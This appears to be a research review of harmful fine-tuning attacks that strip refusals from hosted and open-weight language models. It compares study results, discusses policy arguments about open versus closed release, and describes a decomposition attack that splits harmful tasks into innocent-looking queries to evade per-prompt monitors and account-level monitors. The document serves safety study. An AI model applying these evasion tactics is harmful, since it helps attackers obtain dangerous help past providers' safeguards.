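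### Nine closed models and two open ones

Murphy and colleagues attacked eleven models by combining harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt. They fine-tuned five OpenAI models and three Google models through the companies' own services, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon Bedrock. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on their own hardware.

They scored the results with StrongREJECT, a set of 60 harmful requests in six categories. GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was a refusal, and rated how specific and how convincing it was from 1 to 5. StrongREJECT combines these ratings as

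score = (1 − R) × (S + C − 2) ÷ 8

where R is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, S is the rating for specificity and C the rating for convincingness. A refusal scores 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875. A model's harmfulness score is its average over the requests.

Harmful fine-tuning alone often removed only part of the safeguards. Combining it with the most effective kind of jailbreak raised scores to 0.8 or more, close to the maximum. Several strong jailbreaks used as prompts, without any training, scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. However, two of these methods are meant to be repeated many times, and the researchers ran each only once.

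| Model | Notable result |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.35 after harmful fine-tuning alone, near the maximum with a jailbreak |
| GPT-4o mini | The combined attack was the most effective of all those tested |
| GPT-4.1 | The whole attack took less than an hour, including ten minutes of a person's work |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Lost some general ability after every kind of fine-tuning |
| GPT-4 (partial tests) | With little harmful data, 0.03 after fine-tuning alone and 0.36 with one jailbreak |
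| Claude 3 Haiku | Near the maximum, though Bedrock's data screening blocked some of the runs |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Much more harmful when trained on more harmful data |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Already close to the maximum with little harmful data |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (partial tests) | Same general pattern as the other models |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | Near the maximum under the most intense training |

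OpenAI and Bedrock screened training data at the time, and Google's service did not. Fine-tuning on all three produced models that complied with nearly every request, so screening made the attack harder to carry out but no less effective once the data got through.

Newer models were not safer. Raising the amount of harmful data added around 0.5 to Gemini 1.5 Flash's score but only 0.1 to 0.2 to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Murphy and colleagues think this is because the newer model was already near the maximum score, while the older one learned the harmful behaviour more slowly. If so, the weakness may be hard to separate from the ability to learn a new task from a few examples, which ordinary customers want. However, the trend is based on only a handful of models, and the test ranks them poorly because most of them score near the top.

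The researchers tested the general ability of four OpenAI models with 570 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored about as well after the combined attack as before it, but GPT-4.1 mini scored lower. The margin of error with 570 questions is about three or four percentage points, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. The researchers did not publish a similar test for Claude or Gemini.

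### The February 2025 tests of DeepSeek R1

FAR.AI had published a smaller comparison in February 2025, two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) compared a DeepSeek model with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune. Before the attack, all four models refused almost every request, and Gemini had the highest harmfulness score, at 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%.

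The DeepSeek model in this comparison was R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The researchers tested the full 671-billion-parameter R1 only with jailbreak prompts. The result is therefore good evidence about a large open model, but only indirect evidence about R1.

One tuned version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests. When the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that its answers had become much worse, so they reported a version with a lower score instead. They also looked for requests that the models reliably refused, but even the request refused most often was answered seven times across more than 30 versions of the attack.

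### Later tests, and which models customers can still tune

A separate team repeated part of the finding in October 2025. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (Li, Wang and Li, 2025) reported success rates above 97% on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and between 81% and 99% on three small open models protected by simulated provider checks. A request counted as a success if any of five answers got the top harmfulness rating. This rule is lenient, because a model that gave such an answer half the time would score 97% (1 − 0.5⁵) if the five answers were independent.

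No 2026 study appears to have repeated the full comparison, and most of it can no longer be repeated. The table shows what has happened to the tested models, according to OpenAI, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* and Google Cloud.

| Models | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI's active existing customers can tune them until January 6, 2027, and OpenAI shuts them down on January 14 |
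| GPT-4 | OpenAI set its shutdown for October 23, 2026 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Bedrock stopped accepting new tuning jobs in its main regions on March 10, 2026, and removed the model there in September |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash | Google retired the last versions in September 2025 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google set its retirement for June 1, 2026 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B | Anyone with a copy can still tune them |

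Microsoft's separate service also still offers fine-tuning for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The ranges that Amazon published for tuning Claude 3 Haiku are now mainly of historical interest, and Bedrock may not offer any Claude model for fine-tuning unless it supports Haiku 4.5. Google now offers newer models for tuning, most recently Gemini 3.8 Flash, but nobody seems to have published the same attack on it. The closed-model results therefore describe services as they were in 2025.

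### How fair the comparisons are

None of these studies attacked the same model both through a hosted fine-tuning API and on a private copy, with everything else the same, so they don't isolate the effect of having the weights. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B differ in size, ability and safety training, so similar scores could mean that the type of access made no difference, or that differences between the models offset its effect.

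The closest comparison of hosted and direct weight access on the same model involves gpt-oss-20b. One team removed most of the model's refusals through Tinker, and another did so by attacking its weights directly. The teams used different tests and graders, and Tinker gives customers far more control over training than an API that only accepts fine-tuning job submissions. Still, the results suggest that running the training on a provider's machines does not hinder an attacker who is allowed to write the training loop.

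Murphy and colleagues could also choose the learning rate for Llama and Qwen, but could only scale it through OpenAI's and Google's APIs. This extra control should have favoured the attacks on open models. However, the attacks on closed models came close to the maximum anyway, so better settings could not have added much.

The training data are a bigger problem for the February tests, because each company's model was trained on a different mix. A difference of a few points between GPT-4o and Gemini there therefore means very little. The July experiments used a more uniform mix, though it still differed somewhat between models.

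#### Compliance and real help

StrongREJECT measures whether a model answers clearly and specifically, but not whether the answer is correct or complete, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge. In the February tests, an automated jailbreak sometimes rewrote a harmful request into something almost harmless, and the judge could still give the answer a high score. The MMLU results are weak, indirect evidence of harmful capability, because a model that has kept its general knowledge has probably kept its harmful knowledge too.

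Once every attacked model complies with nearly every request, the important question is how much each one can help. Murphy and colleagues call this question critical and unsolved. Researchers can't test serious crimes in the real world, and a public test hard enough to be informative could itself serve as a set of instructions. The experiments by Murphy and colleagues also covered only questions and answers. Results might differ for an agent carrying out a long task, because mistakes that hardly matter in a single answer can add up over many steps.

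The studies are good evidence for the narrow conclusion that, in 2025, providers' control of the training process did not preserve refusals in the closed models that customers could fine-tune. They are much weaker evidence on whether GPT-4o was more or less dangerous than an open model once refusals had been removed from both.

### The similar-risk argument

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere had already drawn a policy conclusion from the 2023 results. It appeared first in Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, and then in the policy brief by Henderson and colleagues. The argument has three steps:

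1. Companies say that a model is not high-risk if, among other precautions, it refuses harmful requests.
2. Fine-tuning removes the refusals, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 it took similar cost and effort.
3. A closed model with a fine-tuning API therefore has a risk profile closer to that of an open model.

The brief advised policymakers to focus on how people use models, information sharing and risk reduction more than on whether a model is open or closed. Murphy and colleagues went further, arguing that releasing any fine-tunable model amounts to releasing its "evil twin", a model with the same abilities and no safeguards, and that companies should test what the twin can do before release.

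The second step has held up well. Two years after the first experiments, and despite better data screening, other researchers could still remove the safeguards from the strongest fine-tunable models of three companies. The third step needs more evidence. Fine-tuning experiments measure only whether an attacker can get a model without safeguards, but the harm they can do with it also depends on how long they can keep it, how many others can use it and whether anyone notices.

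#### Monitoring and withdrawal

The February tests themselves provide the strongest reply to the similar-risk argument. Murphy and colleagues wrote that a simple filter on the models' answers would have protected the closed models against their attack, and they criticised the companies for not using one. But they also wrote that no known method would guarantee safety against more sophisticated attacks. A provider can add such a filter at any time, whereas someone running R1-Distill-Llama-70B at home can leave it out.

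The difference is even clearer when a provider withdraws a model. When Amazon retired Claude 3 Haiku in Bedrock's main regions, requests to the model there stopped working except under private arrangements, and an attacker's fine-tuned copy would have become unavailable too. Anyone with a copy of Llama-2, an older open-weight model, can still run it.

#### Identity, cost and patching

Restricting who can open an account protects less than monitoring does, because an attacker can use a stolen account. OpenAI tightened its restrictions in 2026 by turning away new fine-tuning customers. It cited falling demand, so the reduction in risk was a side effect of a commercial decision, and another provider could choose to accept new customers.

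Cost hardly separates the two routes, because hosted jobs are cheap and, for very large models, can save the attacker from renting hardware.

By 2025, providers' screening had stopped the attacks of 2023, but a new attack worked on every fine-tunable model that Murphy and colleagues tried. These patches seem to have raised the skill an attacker needs without removing the weakness. They still help, because most people who might misuse a model don't design their own attacks. Open models get no such patches after release, and simple attacks defeated even the hardened ones that Kuo and colleagues tested.

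The Stanford brief is right that refusal training alone doesn't make a tunable closed model safe, and its wording, "closer to", is suitably cautious. Calling the two kinds of release equally risky would go too far, mainly because providers can monitor and withdraw hosted models. These measures help only if providers use them, and in early 2025 providers apparently weren't filtering their tuned models' answers effectively.

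### The capability gap

The best closed models are more capable than the best open ones, so an attacker who succeeds against a closed model may get more out of it. This could outweigh the provider's better controls.

Several 2026 estimates put a number on the gap:

- Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May that the best open-weight models since January had lagged the closed frontier by four months on average. On its index of general capability the gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
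- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On December 3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.
- For hacking and other cyber skills, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, six to seven months behind.

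The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found that open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model towards questions they have seen, on purpose or by accident, so the figure for private questions may be more accurate.

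Stronger models may also lose less of their performance when someone gets past their safeguards. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on five benchmarks under 28 jailbreaks. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. The study used jailbreak prompts, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuning. If it does, an attacker who succeeds against a stronger model would start with a more capable model and lose less of its performance.

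However, these estimates all compare open models with the closed frontier, which customers can't fine-tune. GPT-4.1, the newest OpenAI model on the self-serve platform, dates from April 2025. Even if the best open models are ten months behind, they match the closed frontier of about February 2026. With safeguards removed from both, an attacker would probably get more from today's best open model than from GPT-4.1.

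Gemini 3.8 Flash is harder to assess because it is recent and the published estimates don't include a comparison with the best open models. If a provider opened its newest model to fine-tuning, the argument that hosted fine-tuning gives attackers a more capable model than open weights do would fully apply again. For now, attackers can prompt the closed models that would help them most, but can't fine-tune them.

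### Using a closed model and an open one together

An attacker can also combine open and closed models. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) studies an attacker who has a weak open model without safeguards and can send prompts to a strong closed model that refuses harmful requests. The open model lacks the knowledge to complete the harmful task alone, so the attacker splits the task into smaller questions that look harmless, sends them to the closed model, and uses the open model to assemble the answers.

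They measure what the closed model adds as

uplift = success rate with both models − success rate with the weak model alone

To make the test informative, they needed questions that a weak model gets wrong, a safety-trained model refuses, and a strong model could answer if it didn't refuse. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 in biology, all multiple choice. The weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, did about as well as guessing on these questions. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly.

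| Closed model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak prompt | Combined with the open model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, which would put the uplift from GPT-5 at about 26 percentage points. Combined use made the most difference on GPT-5, which answered the fewest questions of any model in the table when asked directly. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions but 48% of the smaller ones. An ordinary jailbreak did better than combined use on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered many of the questions anyway.

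The study is limited by its small sample of fifty multiple-choice questions and by treating an answer as correct when several strong models agreed on it. A person carrying out a real task would also have to work out which smaller questions to ask, and would have no answer options to choose from. Qwen2.5-7B is also very small by current standards. A stripped copy of a leading 2026 open model could do much more alone, so the closed model might add less on the same questions and be useful mainly on harder ones.

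Combined use is a problem for both the similar-risk argument and its critics. The attacker never fine-tunes the closed model, so closing a fine-tuning API does not stop the attack. The provider still has its logs, but each logged question looks innocent. Brown and colleagues give the example of fraudsters who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at every stage of recruitment. Requests for a cover letter or for help with an interview question are ordinary, and only the whole series reveals the fraud.

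For this reason they recommend that providers look at a customer's queries together. A monitor would record each account's past questions and answers, and block the account when the record as a whole suggests misuse. Early versions looked promising in their tests, while these questions were much harder to detect than jailbreaks when each prompt was checked on its own. The approach depends on linking queries to the same customer, so an attacker could weaken it by spreading the questions over several accounts. The provider also can't see how the answers are combined, because the open model does this on the attacker's own machine.
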